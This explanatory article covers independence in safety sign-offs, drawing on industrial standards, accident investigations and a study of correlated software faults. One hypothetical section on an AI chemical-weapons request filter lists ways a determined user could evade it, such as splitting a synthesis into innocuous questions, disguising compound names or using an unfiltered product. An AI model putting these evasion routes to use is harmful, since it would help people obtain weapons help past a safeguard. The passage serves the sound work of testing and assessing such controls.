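# Independent safety sign-off: who may certify risk controls, who approves the remaining risk, and by what threshold

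## What is a safety sign-off, and who takes part in it?

A safety sign-off is a recorded act in which a named person or body takes responsibility for a judgement about a hazardous system, usually before the system goes into use. The judgement may be that the system's safeguards are adequate, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. Chemical plants, aircraft manufacturers, nuclear operators and armed forces have long relied on sign-offs, and the companies that build the most capable AI models now use versions of them. How much protection a sign-off gives depends largely on who signs and whether that person helped to build the system.

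### Hazards, controls and what remains

Safety engineers give fixed meanings to everyday words such as "hazard" and "risk". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper that compares AI developers' safety arguments with those of older industries, follows an international standard in defining them. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a tank of chlorine or an AI model's knowledge of nerve agents. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

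The best treatment for a hazard is to remove it. When that isn't possible, engineers add risk controls, which make the harm less likely or less severe. A relief valve makes a pressure vessel less likely to burst, while a blast-resistant control room reduces the number of deaths if it does. Residual risk is the risk left once the controls are in place, and there is always some. For example, a nuclear plant cannot run without radioactive material, so a spill remains possible. Someone has to decide whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. Under the British regulatory principle of ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", risk reduction may stop once a further step would cost grossly more than it is worth.

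The reasoning behind such a decision is often set out in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. A good safety case is developed alongside the system, from the first design to decommissioning. Engineers use the term "paper safety" when a safety case is only a formality. Feakins and colleagues fear that AI developers could end up with the same problem if they start building the safety case only just before deployment.

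### Three acts under one word

People use "sign-off" for three different acts. Verifying a control means showing that it works as specified. A test bench is enough for most of this work. Certifying the controls means judging that they are adequate, including that the specification itself is right, which also takes knowledge of what might go wrong. Accepting the residual risk means deciding that the system may run with the danger that remains, which takes the authority to decide on behalf of everyone exposed.

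An explosion in Louisville, Kentucky, shows how much verification and certification can differ. On 12 November 2024, a 2,500-gallon reactor burst at a plant that made caramel colouring for food, killing two workers and seriously injuring three people. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate, found that a vent valve had failed in the closed position (*Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson*, 2026). Heat and pressure built up inside the reactor, and the sugar in the batch began to decompose, releasing heat faster than the cooling water could remove it.

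The reactor had an emergency relief line for excess pressure. The line held a rupture disc, a metal plate that bursts at a set pressure, and behind it a relief valve. Both were set to open at 75 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), the most the vessel was supposed to hold. Both opened and the pressure dipped, but it rose again and reached 237 psig before the reactor burst, about three minutes after the relief line had opened.

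The CSB concluded that the relief system "functioned as designed" but was far too small. The explosion had damaged the valve too badly for a pressure test, so investigators tested the same model of valve from the reactor next door. It opened at 77 psig, within tolerance. The original valve would have passed its test too, but it was the bottleneck. It had an opening of 4.186 square inches, and handling the reaction would have required at least 16.74, four times as much. According to modelling for the investigation, the rupture disc alone, with no valve behind it, should have relieved enough pressure to save the reactor.

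The failure was in the judgement of adequacy. In 2012 the company tested the ingredients of another product, saw a sudden rise in temperature and pressure, and then fitted larger relief systems to two of its reactors. It kept almost no record of why. The team that designed the new reactor's installation in 2021 did not know about those tests, and based the relief system on that of an older reactor for which the plant had no documented design basis. An internal review identified the need for a hazard analysis, but the plant then decided it didn't need one because the new design was a copy.

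Whether a relief system is adequate also depends on where it discharges, not only on its size. In 2018, the emergency relief system at a Kuraray chemical plant discharged flammable ethylene through a horizontal pipe into an area where contractors were working, some of them welding. The accident injured 23 people, and the CSB named the system's design as the cause.

Risk acceptance played little part in the Louisville case, because nobody at the plant knew that the sugar could react in this way, and an approver can weigh only the risks that someone has found. Accepting risk is more a management decision than a technical finding. *Security authorization to operate*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a senior official's decision to authorise an information system to operate and to "explicitly accept the risk". That includes risk to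 individuals, other organisations and the nation, so the official accepts it on behalf of people who have not agreed to it. The Louisville plant also put such people at risk. The explosion threw the reactor's 2,000-pound shell 245 feet into a residential yard, where it came to rest against a house.

### The four roles

Four roles recur wherever organisations handle hazards this way. The control author designs or writes a risk control. The operator runs the system and the control day to day. The assessor examines whether the controls are adequate and reports a judgement. The approver accepts the residual risk and permits release. Each may be one person, a team or an outside body.

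NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024), a guide to managing security and privacy risk in information systems, divides the work along similar lines. The owner implements and verifies the controls, and a control assessor examines them. An "authorizing official" decides whether to accept the risk and may not delegate that decision. The owner picks the assessor, but the authorizing official sets how independent the assessor has to be. The guide also lets a system's security officer, who helps select the controls, act as their assessor, but only for low-impact systems, where a failure would do less damage.

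An imaginary plant, better run than the one in Louisville, shows why the roles matter. A process engineer works out the worst reaction she thinks possible and sizes the reactor's relief valve for it. A shift crew will run the reactor. A second engineer checks the chemistry without starting from her calculation and looks for a reaction worse than the one she assumed. The plant's director reads his report and decides whether production may begin.

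If the engineer who sized the valve also assesses it, she will probably catch slips in her arithmetic. But if she did not think of a runaway sugar reaction when she designed the valve, she is likely to miss it again when she checks, because she starts from the same understanding of the process. The Louisville plant did not have even this check, since it skipped the hazard analysis altogether.

If a member of the shift crew does the assessing, the problem is more about incentives, because an unfavourable finding stops his own production. *The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000*, which cover a similar case in Britain, forbid anyone to operate a pressure system without a written scheme under which a "competent person" periodically examines all its protective devices. That person may be an employee. The Health and Safety Executive's guidance page, *Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000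 (PSSR)*, adds that an in-house examiner should be independent of the company's operating functions and have enough authority to stop the equipment. The rules on who writes the scheme are less strict. The trade article *Who is competent?* quotes official guidance that allows the same in-house person to both write the examination scheme and certify it as suitable.

Combining the roles of assessor and approver causes a different problem. An assessor with doubts normally has to raise them with someone else, but one who can also accept the risk may settle them privately, leaving a record with a single signature and no sign of the doubts.

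### The same example with a filter

AI developers usually set out when a model needs controls in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities of their most advanced models call for which safeguards, and on who decides. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All twelve policies describe safeguards for models in use. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risk and needs stronger protection, and nine give conditions for halting deployment. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

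A hypothetical developer's tests suggest that a new model could help a novice make a chemical weapon. The developer adds a filter, a smaller model that reads every request and blocks those for this kind of help. The control author is the team that defines a dangerous request and trains the filter on examples. The operator is the team that runs the filter in the live product and sets how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it. If the setting is too strict, the filter also blocks harmless requests from chemistry students.

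Verifying the filter is fairly simple. Testers send it requests that fit the written definition and count how many it stops. To certify the filter, an assessor has to ask whether the definition covers what a determined person would try. Such a person might split a synthesis into harmless-looking questions, disguise the name of a compound, or reach the model through another product that does not run the filter. The approver, perhaps a senior executive, then decides whether the remaining chance that someone succeeds is tolerable.

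When the team that wrote the filter also assesses it, the weak point is likely to be the test. People who wrote the training examples tend to write test questions in the same style, so the filter passes because the test resembles its training data. The valve's designer faces a version of this problem, but it is worse for the filter's team for two reasons. First, people who want a weapon will search for gaps in the filter, while the valve has no such adversary. Second, the valve's designer works under an engineering code, which requires the vessel's owner or operator to determine every scenario that could cause excess pressure. Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no comparable set of settled standards from which to derive safety requirements. The team that writes a filter may therefore also write the standard for it, and if that team then certifies the filter, nobody else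 has examined either one.

Here, the operator can take on the approver's role almost unnoticed. A product team that receives complaints about blocked customers may relax the filter's setting as a routine change. More dangerous requests then get through, so the team has accepted additional risk without a sign-off.

### The three lines model

Large companies usually assign these roles by department, and many describe the arrangement with the "three lines" model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The IIA published the model in 2013 as the "three lines of defense" and, according to The IIA's *Statements of Position*, issued its latest revision on 8 July 2026. Management, the first line, owns the risks and designs and operates the controls. The second line consists of specialists, in risk management or compliance for instance, who support, monitor and challenge management. Internal audit,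 the third line, gives independent assurance about the whole arrangement and may offer advice, but it makes no management decisions. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, adds that internal audit reports to the board on its work, which makes it easier for auditors to raise problems without pressure from the managers concerned.

In this scheme, control authors and operators belong mostly to the first line, as does an approver who is a manager. Assessors may sit in the second or third line. The second line fits these roles less neatly because, in the 2013 text, its functions "help build and/or monitor" the first line's controls, so one department can be both control author and assessor. Norman Marks, a commentator on risk and governance, argues in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* that the 2026 wording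 is looser still. He prefers it to the 2020 version, which had the second line "oversee" the first, but complains that it now fits far too many departments. His example is information security, which designs and runs its own controls and also advises and challenges others.

His objection matters for sign-offs because a department's place in the model does not show whether it has judged its own work. A risk team might draft the definition of a dangerous request for the chemistry filter and, months later, review whether the filter is adequate, and it would belong to the second line both times. The IIA does address one overlap of this kind by requiring safeguards for the audit function's independence when the head of internal audit takes on second-line duties.

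## What makes an assessor independent?

An assessor can be independent of a project in one respect but not in another. A consultant from another company may have had no part in designing a safety device but still depend for her fee on the manager who wants to start using it. An engineer inside the company may have nothing to fear from that manager but may have helped design the device she now has to judge. Standards for assessors therefore divide independence into parts, and several standards require more independence as the possible harm grows.

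*Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), a guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation wrote for its own inspectors, defines independence as freedom from conditions that threaten a person's ability to do the job without bias. People can demonstrate it by having no line-management responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it, and no earlier part in developing the ideas or decisions under review. The guide also expects them to know enough to challenge the reasoning.

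Accountants distinguish between being independent and looking independent. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes an international code of ethics for the profession and released the 2025 edition in October 2025 (IESBA, *Now Available*, 2025). The copy published by ACCA, a professional body, defines independence of mind as a state in which no outside influence compromises the accountant's judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that the accountant's judgement had been compromised. Appearance matters because people who rely on a sign-off can't observe the assessor's state of mind and have to judge by who employs her, who pays her and what she worked on before.

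### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers usually divide independence into technical, managerial and financial independence. This division comes from IEEE 1012, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for verification and validation. Verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it also meets the need behind that specification. When people outside the development effort do this work, engineers call it independent verification and validation, or IV&V. Jabatan Digital Negara's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government handbook that follows the standard's 2012 edition, requires all three kinds of independence, "both in reality and perceptions".

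Technical independence concerns who does the checking and what tools they use. *Why IV&V Matters*, a paper on US government software projects, requires only that nobody on the checking team took part in the development. Software Testing Genius' *Pros and Cons of deploying an Independent V and V Contractor*, a trade article, adds that the team should use its own test and analysis tools whenever it can. If the checkers borrow the developers' simulator, any mistake in it carries over into their tests.

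NASA offers some evidence for this in its software engineering handbook. Problems emerged in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. New tools and perspectives then revealed further problems, some of which could have endangered crews. The account draws on the experience of NASA's own IV&V programme, which has an interest in the conclusion. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from independence and how much from looking again with better tools.

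Managerial independence means that the checking team belongs to an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers. The team decides which parts of the system to examine, by what methods and when. It also sends its findings to senior management without the developers reviewing or approving them first. If a draft report has to go through the project manager, a finding of "inadequate" can be softened to "adequate, with recommendations" before anyone senior reads it.

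Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the assessor's budget. An assessor who is free to report anything may still lack the money for the test that would have found a fault. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, say that large software changes close to a deadline call for more checking, but the deadline and a tight budget can lead managers to do less. An outside evaluator of an AI model would face a similar limit if the developer decided how much testing to pay for.

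### From another person to another organisation

IEEE 1012's dimensions describe kinds of independence. IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems such as automatic shutdowns, instead sets out how far the assessor must stand from the work. Part 1 of the standard, in clause 8, requires a functional safety assessment, which is a judgement of whether the system achieves the safety required of it. It recognises three degrees of distance:

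- An independent person took no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it.
- An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work.
- An independent organisation is separate from those responsible in its management and other resources.

The required degree of independence depends on how bad an accident could be, or on the system's safety integrity level (SIL), which measures how reliable a safety function must be. A SIL 1 function that acts only in an emergency must fail less than once in ten times the plant needs it. Each further level cuts the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten, so a SIL 4 function must fail less than once in 10,000 times. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide from a maker of industrial control equipment, quotes the SIL table from the standard's second edition (2010). The table for consequences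 follows the same pattern, so one grid can show both.

| Assessor | SIL 1, or minor injury | SIL 2, or one death or serious permanent injury | SIL 3, or several deaths | SIL 4, or very many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Enough | Enough in easier cases | Not enough | Not enough |
| Independent department | More than required | Needed in harder cases | Enough in easier cases | Not enough |
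| Independent organisation | More than required | More than required | Needed in harder cases | Required |

The two middle columns leave room for judgement. A case is harder if the design is new or complex, the technology is unfamiliar, or the company has little experience with similar systems. The rule requires a more independent assessor when the people close to the work are more likely to share a misunderstanding of it.

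The consequence scale determines how independent the assessor must be for the hazard analysis and later operation, while the SIL scale determines this for the safety system's design and construction. Suppose an explosion could kill several people, but other protections reduce the risk enough that the electronic shutdown only has to reach SIL 1. A colleague from the designers' department who did not work on the design may then assess the shutdown, but the hazard analysis needs an assessor from at least a different department.

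An "independent organisation" can be part of the same company. Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required* reproduces an explanation from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the standard. A large company may use an internal organisation that has the right skills and is separate from the main development in management and resources. A small company may have to look outside even for an independent person. Intertek, a testing company, advertises itself in *Functional Safety IEC 61508-1 Clause 8* (2026) as an independent assessment organisation for SIL 3 and above. However, the standard always requires an independent organisation only at SIL 4; at SIL 3, the requirement depends on the case.

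Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262, which rates hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D (automotive safety integrity levels, with D the most demanding). The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, explains that the functional safety assessment must be more independent at higher ASILs. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 uses four grades of independence. Under I0 the check is advisable but not compulsory, and anyone but the author may do it. Under I1 the check is compulsory, and someone other than the author must still do it. Under I2 the assessor must come from outside the author's team and report to a different direct superior. Under I3 the assessor must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and release authority.

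For the overall safety assessment, ISO 26262 requires nothing at ASIL A, I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. The review of the hazard analysis needs I3 whatever the rating. This makes sense because the hazard analysis produces the rating. Otherwise, a team that underestimated a hazard would also lower the independence required of the person checking its estimate.

I1 corresponds roughly to IEC 61508's independent person and I3 to its independent department, while I2 falls between them. ISO 26262 has no grade that corresponds to an independent organisation, so a carmaker's own staff may assess even its most dangerous systems. However, I3 also covers who has the power to release the product, which IEC 61508's definitions leave out. This matters because an assessor whose own boss can approve the launch is in a weaker position than the organisation chart suggests.

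### Freedom from cost and schedule

The American nuclear rule defines independence less by department than by freedom from cost and schedule pressure. Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal energy regulations has governed quality assurance at nuclear power plants since 1970. Its first criterion covers the people who check that others have done safety-related work correctly. NRC (2009), a set of slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, quotes the central requirement that these people have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, recommend or provide solutions, and verify that the plant has carried them out. They must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

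A company can satisfy this rule with many different structures, which is both a strength and a weakness. The rule directly addresses the usual source of pressure on an assessor, but it doesn't define how much is "sufficient". It does less to prevent assessors from assessing their own work. Someone who may both provide a solution and verify its implementation can end up checking a fix she designed. The rule doesn't clearly distinguish verifying that the plant has installed a fix from judging whether the fix is adequate.

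NQA-1, an American industry standard for nuclear quality assurance, is somewhat firmer. In the wording reproduced by EFCOG, a group of US energy facility contractors, checkers also ensure that further work on a faulty item is controlled until someone has dealt with the fault, and they have direct access to managers who can act. Checkers are also to be independent of cost and schedule, without the qualification "when opposed to safety considerations", so an assessor need not first prove that cost or schedule conflicts with safety.

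On 1 July 2026, as part of a revision of its reactor rules, the NRC proposed Appendix T, which applicants could choose instead of Appendix B. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Appendix T would match quality assurance to the risk that each part of a plant presents and would let the agency drop oversight of some suppliers. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in July that the final rule should go to the commission for review around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

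British practice puts more emphasis on the assessors' place in the company. ONR expects each nuclear licensee to have an "independent challenge capability", people whose job is to question decisions that could affect nuclear safety and require a justification for them. ONR's guide is not legally binding, but inspectors use it to judge whether a licensee's arrangements are good enough. The challengers may have other duties, but when they challenge a decision, they should report to people who are not responsible for delivering the result in question. They should also have direct access to the most senior nuclear safety officer and, through that person, to the board.

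The guide distinguishes challenge from advice. An adviser helps managers make a good decision and may well have a stake in it, so advice "is often not independent". Good advice means fewer bad decisions reach the challengers, but it cannot replace challenge. ONR therefore looks for a clear separation between staff who support line management and staff who challenge it, in different teams if necessary. This separation addresses the weakness Norman Marks criticised in the three lines model, which is that one department can help design a control and later review it.

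The challengers have power mainly because they are hard to ignore. They can advise managers to halt an activity, but ONR does not ask that they have the authority to order a halt. If management decides not to act on a formal letter of concern from them, it should reply and record its reasons. They have more power at certain points, such as the start-up of new plant or its return to service, where ONR looks for arrangements that require their agreement. The guide also rules out assessing one's own work.

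### Inspection bodies and the company boundary

ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, the organisations that examine products, plants and installations for faults. Until 2026 it sorted them into three types. Type A bodies were independent third parties. Type B bodies were separate units that inspected only for their own parent organisation. A type C body belonged to a company that also made or used the kinds of items it inspected, and it could inspect for outsiders too. A new edition, published on 27 March 2026, has only two types, A and non-A. Inspection bodies have three years to move to it, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* by UKAS, Britain's accreditation service.

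NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from Australia's accreditation authority, sets out the independence requirements for inspection bodies. Neither a type A body nor the legal entity it belongs to may design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items the body inspects, or similar competing items. A body also cannot be type A if common ownership, shared board members, a shared chain of command or a contract links it to a company that does any of these things, and the link could influence the outcome of an inspection. Every other body is type non-A and needs safeguards that separate inspection from its parent's other activities. At a non-A body, the same person may not both design and inspect an item unless the inspection scheme explicitly allows it and the results do not suffer.

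The new edition also separates impartiality from independence, which people often confuse. *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026), from CITA, an international association for vehicle inspection, points out that every inspection body must be impartial, while independence is only a category used to classify these bodies. Independence concerns the inspector's position, which makes it easier or harder for her to judge impartially.

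ISO (2026) says it dropped a type to reduce ambiguity, and UKAS describes the independence requirements as stronger. NATA matches the type non-A requirements to the section of the 2012 edition on type C, the loosest of the old categories. The old type B rules kept a unit's inspectors out of the design, manufacture and use of the items they inspected. The drawback of the change is that a unit that still works this way now has the same label as one whose staff design some items and inspect others, so customers will have to ask about the safeguards to tell the two apart.

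### The self-review threat

The IESBA Code for accountants defines the self-review threat as the risk that an accountant will fail to properly evaluate an earlier judgement or activity on which her present work relies. The threat exists whether the earlier work was her own or that of anyone else in her firm or employing organisation.

The Code lists four other threats to objectivity: self-interest, intimidation, advocacy and familiarity. Advocacy means promoting a client's position so far that objectivity suffers, and familiarity means growing too sympathetic to people after a long or close relationship. When an accountant finds a threat that an informed outsider would think unacceptable, she has to remove its cause, apply a safeguard that reduces it to an acceptable level, or give up the work.

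The Code gives auditors a two-part test for self-review. For example, an accounting firm might want to build stock-valuation software for a company whose accounts it audits. The firm asks whether the software's results will affect the accounts or the controls over them, and whether its own auditors will evaluate or rely on its consultants' work. If there is a risk of both, the work might create a self-review threat.

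If the client is an ordinary private company, the firm may be able to go ahead with safeguards, such as using consultants who are not on the audit team or having an uninvolved colleague review the work. If the client is a "public interest entity", such as a listed company or a bank, the firm must refuse, even if the effect on the accounts would be small. Under the Code, no safeguard can reduce the threat to an acceptable level in this case.

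Auditors of public interest entities may still give advice on matters that come up during the audit, as long as they do not take over management's responsibilities. They can report that a control is weak and recommend improvements, which is close to what a safety assessor does when she rejects a design and explains why. They may not build the new control and then audit it. Safety standards generally draw a similar line, but rarely in this much detail.

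The Code also normally limits a partner to seven years in charge of auditing a public interest entity, after which they must stay off that client's audit for five years. IEC 61508's levels of independence have no time limit, so an engineer could assess the same designers' work for twenty years and still count as an independent person.

Some of the Code's rules cover reviewers inside the firm. *Objectivity of an engagement quality reviewer*, from the English accountancy body ICAEW, describes the risks when a colleague reviews an audit. A self-review threat can arise if the reviewer worked on the audit. A self-interest threat can arise if two partners review each other's audits, since each has a reason to be lenient. An engineering company would create the same problem if it had two departments assess each other's designs, even though each assessor would come from an independent department.

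### One engineer, several answers

Suppose a chemical company asks an engineer in its process safety department whether a shutdown system is adequate. The automation department designed the system, which cuts a reactor's heating when the pressure climbs too high. The engineer took no part in the design, does her own calculations and has a different manager from the designers. But both managers report to the same engineering director, who sets both departments' budgets, can release the system for use and has promised the board a start-up date. All of these rules can be applied to her position, though most were not written for chemical plants.

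| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1012, technical | Pass | She stayed out of the design and does her own analysis |
| IEEE 1012, managerial | Fail | Her department answers to the director who runs the project |
| IEEE 1012, financial | Fail | The same director controls her budget |
| IEC 61508, independent department | Pass | The designers work in another department |
| IEC 61508, independent organisation | Fail | The departments share management and resources |
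| ISO 26262, grade I2 | Pass | She and the designers have different direct superiors |
| ISO 26262, grade I3 | Fail | One director controls management, resources and release |
| Appendix B, Criterion I | Probably fail | She reports to someone with a start-up date to meet |
| ONR guidance | Fail | Her reporting line leads to the person who must deliver |
| ISO/IEC 17020, type A | Fail | Her company designs and uses the system |
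| ISO/IEC 17020, type non-A | Pass, with safeguards | Someone else did the design |
| IESBA Code, self-review | Threat present | Colleagues in her organisation did the work |

She may therefore assess a SIL 2 shutdown system under IEC 61508, and a SIL 3 one if the design is familiar. It is less certain whether she may assess the hazard analysis. If an explosion could kill several people and the company has little experience with the chemistry, as at the Louisville plant, the rules favour an independent organisation.

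The company could help her pass many of the tests she now fails without hiring anyone. It could move process safety under a safety director with a separate budget, no share in the start-up target and direct access to the board. She would then have a good case under the managerial and financial tests, grade I3, Appendix B and the ONR guidance, and her department might count as an independent organisation. She would still fail type A, which requires an assessor from outside the company. There would also still be a self-review threat, because her colleagues wrote what she assesses. If the company were held to the rule for auditors of listed companies, no reorganisation would remove that threat.

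Earlier involvement in the design could compromise the assessor's independence more than her position in the organisation. Suppose the designers had phoned her for help six months earlier and she had suggested the pressure at which the system should act. She would now be assessing a value she had suggested herself. She would no longer pass on technical independence or qualify as an independent person under IEC 61508, and she would breach ONR's condition that she took no part in developing the decision. The same would apply to an outside consultant who had given that advice.

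## Can the person who wrote a control also certify it?

Most standards would bar an engineer from serving as assessor if she had once suggested a shutdown pressure to the designers over the phone. She would have grounds to complain, because the designers called her for her knowledge of the reactor, and her replacement will probably understand it less well. Whether excluding her makes the plant safer depends on how many more flaws she would find than her replacement, and on how many of the designers' mistakes she would repeat.

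### What the author knows

People who build or run a system know things about it that never reach the paperwork. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator of British military flying, makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing risks because the operator understands the system. The manual traces this idea to Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire, which killed 167 people. Cullen wanted the people a failure would hurt to organise safety themselves, and he saw the safety case as their way of proving to themselves that their work was safe. He also expected them to keep discussing it with a regulator, so he was not arguing that they should be the only judges.

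It is also quicker and easier to have the author certify the control than to find an outsider. An outsider has to learn the system before she can criticise it, and she learns much of it from the people she is assessing. In a narrow field, such as runaway reactions in sugar, a company may know of only a few people who could do the job, and it has probably already asked most of them for advice.

Early advice from assessors is also valuable, because a flaw found on a drawing takes an afternoon to fix. The same flaw in a finished plant may require a rebuild, which gives managers a reason to leave it unfixed. If assessors had to stay silent until the design was complete, they would remain independent but find many flaws too late.

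Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, argues that authors should look for flaws in their own safety cases. Authors usually leave criticism to a reviewer at the end, so they concentrate on evidence in their favour, and the safety case describes a finished design instead of influencing it. In Hawkins's method, authors stop after each step of the argument, list the serious ways it could be wrong, and address each one before continuing. An independent review still follows.

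He illustrates the method with an insulin pump. The team begins with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. When they check whether the list is complete, they recall that materials in earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, and they add a fourth. They also ask whether a user might modify the pump, but rule this out because they believe the design doesn't allow it and their own pre-release tests support that belief. The same team made the claim, raised the objection, ran the tests and dismissed the objection. An independent reviewer might want to try taking the pump apart. Because the pump is only an illustration, it can't show how often people find mistakes in their own work.

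### What the author is likely to miss

Hawkins wants authors to criticise themselves because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. Others doubt that self-criticism is enough. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some common criticisms of safety cases but accept the one about confirmation bias as credible.

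Confirmation bias can also spread to the reviewer. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, has suggested that a regulator who reads one starts to think like the people who wrote it, when he should be acting as their adversary. In reply, Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, civil aviation's designated engineering representatives (DERs) don't suffer badly from it. DERs are engineers who make certification findings on the regulator's behalf, and many of them work for the manufacturer. The challenge is reasonable, but Ladkin gave no figures to show that these engineers are free of the bias.

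An author also has a stake in whether her control passes. If she rejects it, she admits a mistake and gives herself more work, possibly with a launch date approaching. Psychologists have measured how much such a stake shifts people's judgement, even when they are trying to be fair.

Her tests, like the filter team's test questions, are also likely to cover only the failures she designed for. This would be true even if she were honest and had nothing to gain.

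### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

A short formula shows how much shared assumptions can matter. Suppose that a control has a flaw, that the author misses it with probability p, and that the assessor, working alone, would also miss it with probability p. Let r be the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, the author's miss tells us nothing about whether the assessor will miss the flaw too. If r is 1, they always miss the same flaws. The probability that both miss it is

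p² + r·p(1 − p)

The term p² is the probability that two unconnected people both miss the flaw. The rest is the covariance of their misses, which is the extra risk from shared blind spots. Dividing the whole expression by p gives p + r(1 − p), the probability that the assessor misses a flaw that the author has already missed. With p = 0.2, the results are:

| Correlation r | Both miss the flaw | Share of the author's missed flaws that the assessor catches |
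|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The right-hand column matters most to anyone relying on the sign-off. At r = 0.5, the assessor still catches 80% of all flaws, so she looks just as competent. But the author has already removed most of the flaws the assessor would catch, and she finds only 40% of those that remain. An author who certifies her own control is close to the bottom row, r = 1, but not quite there, because a second look on another day will catch some slips.

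We can also use the formula to weigh an assessor's knowledge against her independence. If the author misses a flaw with probability a and the assessor with probability b, and their misses have correlation r, both miss it with probability ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)). For example, an author might miss 20% of flaws, and an insider who knows the system well might miss only 10%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 8% of flaws are missed by both. An outsider whose misses are unrelated to the author's would do equally well even if she missed 40%. Her independence can therefore make up for knowing much less about the system, but only up to a point. If she missed 60% of flaws, 12% would be missed by both her and the author, and the insider would be the better choice.

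Two people who have never met can still tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose that half of all flaws are easy and nobody misses them, while the other half are hard and each person misses them with probability 0.4. Each person then misses 20% of all flaws. Both miss a hard flaw with probability 0.16, so 8% of all flaws are missed by both, which is what a correlation of 0.25 between their misses would produce. Moving the assessor to another department or company would not change this figure, because it results from some flaws being harder to find than others.

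### Programs that failed together

Software engineers tested a similar assumption in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system runs them all and follows the majority. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently, because two of them will then almost never fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether the versions do fail independently.

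Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of another program already tested on several million cases.

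The programs rarely failed. Six never did, and the average failure rate was about seven in 10,000 cases. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 127 if the programs had failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

The correlation r behind these joint failures averaged only about 0.02 over all pairs of programs, yet a pair failed together about 36 times as often as chance would predict. In the formula, a small correlation matters more when failures are rare. At p = 0.2, a correlation of 0.02 raises the chance of a joint miss only from 4% to 4.3%. At p = 0.0007, p² is about one in two million, while the correlation term is about 14 in a million, so nearly all joint failures come from shared weaknesses. As authors and assessors get better, shared blind spots account for a larger share of what they both miss.

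About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others had to check whether three points lay on a straight line and forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, and saw no ambiguity in the specification. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

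All 45 faults had survived the acceptance tests. One explanation Knight and Leveson considered is that compilers and tests tend to catch individual slips, so the faults that remain are mostly shared misunderstandings. If safety reviews work the same way, an assessor who sees a control after its author has tested it thoroughly will face flaws that are unusually hard to catch.

The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had championed N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. They cited their own study of six programs, in which only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

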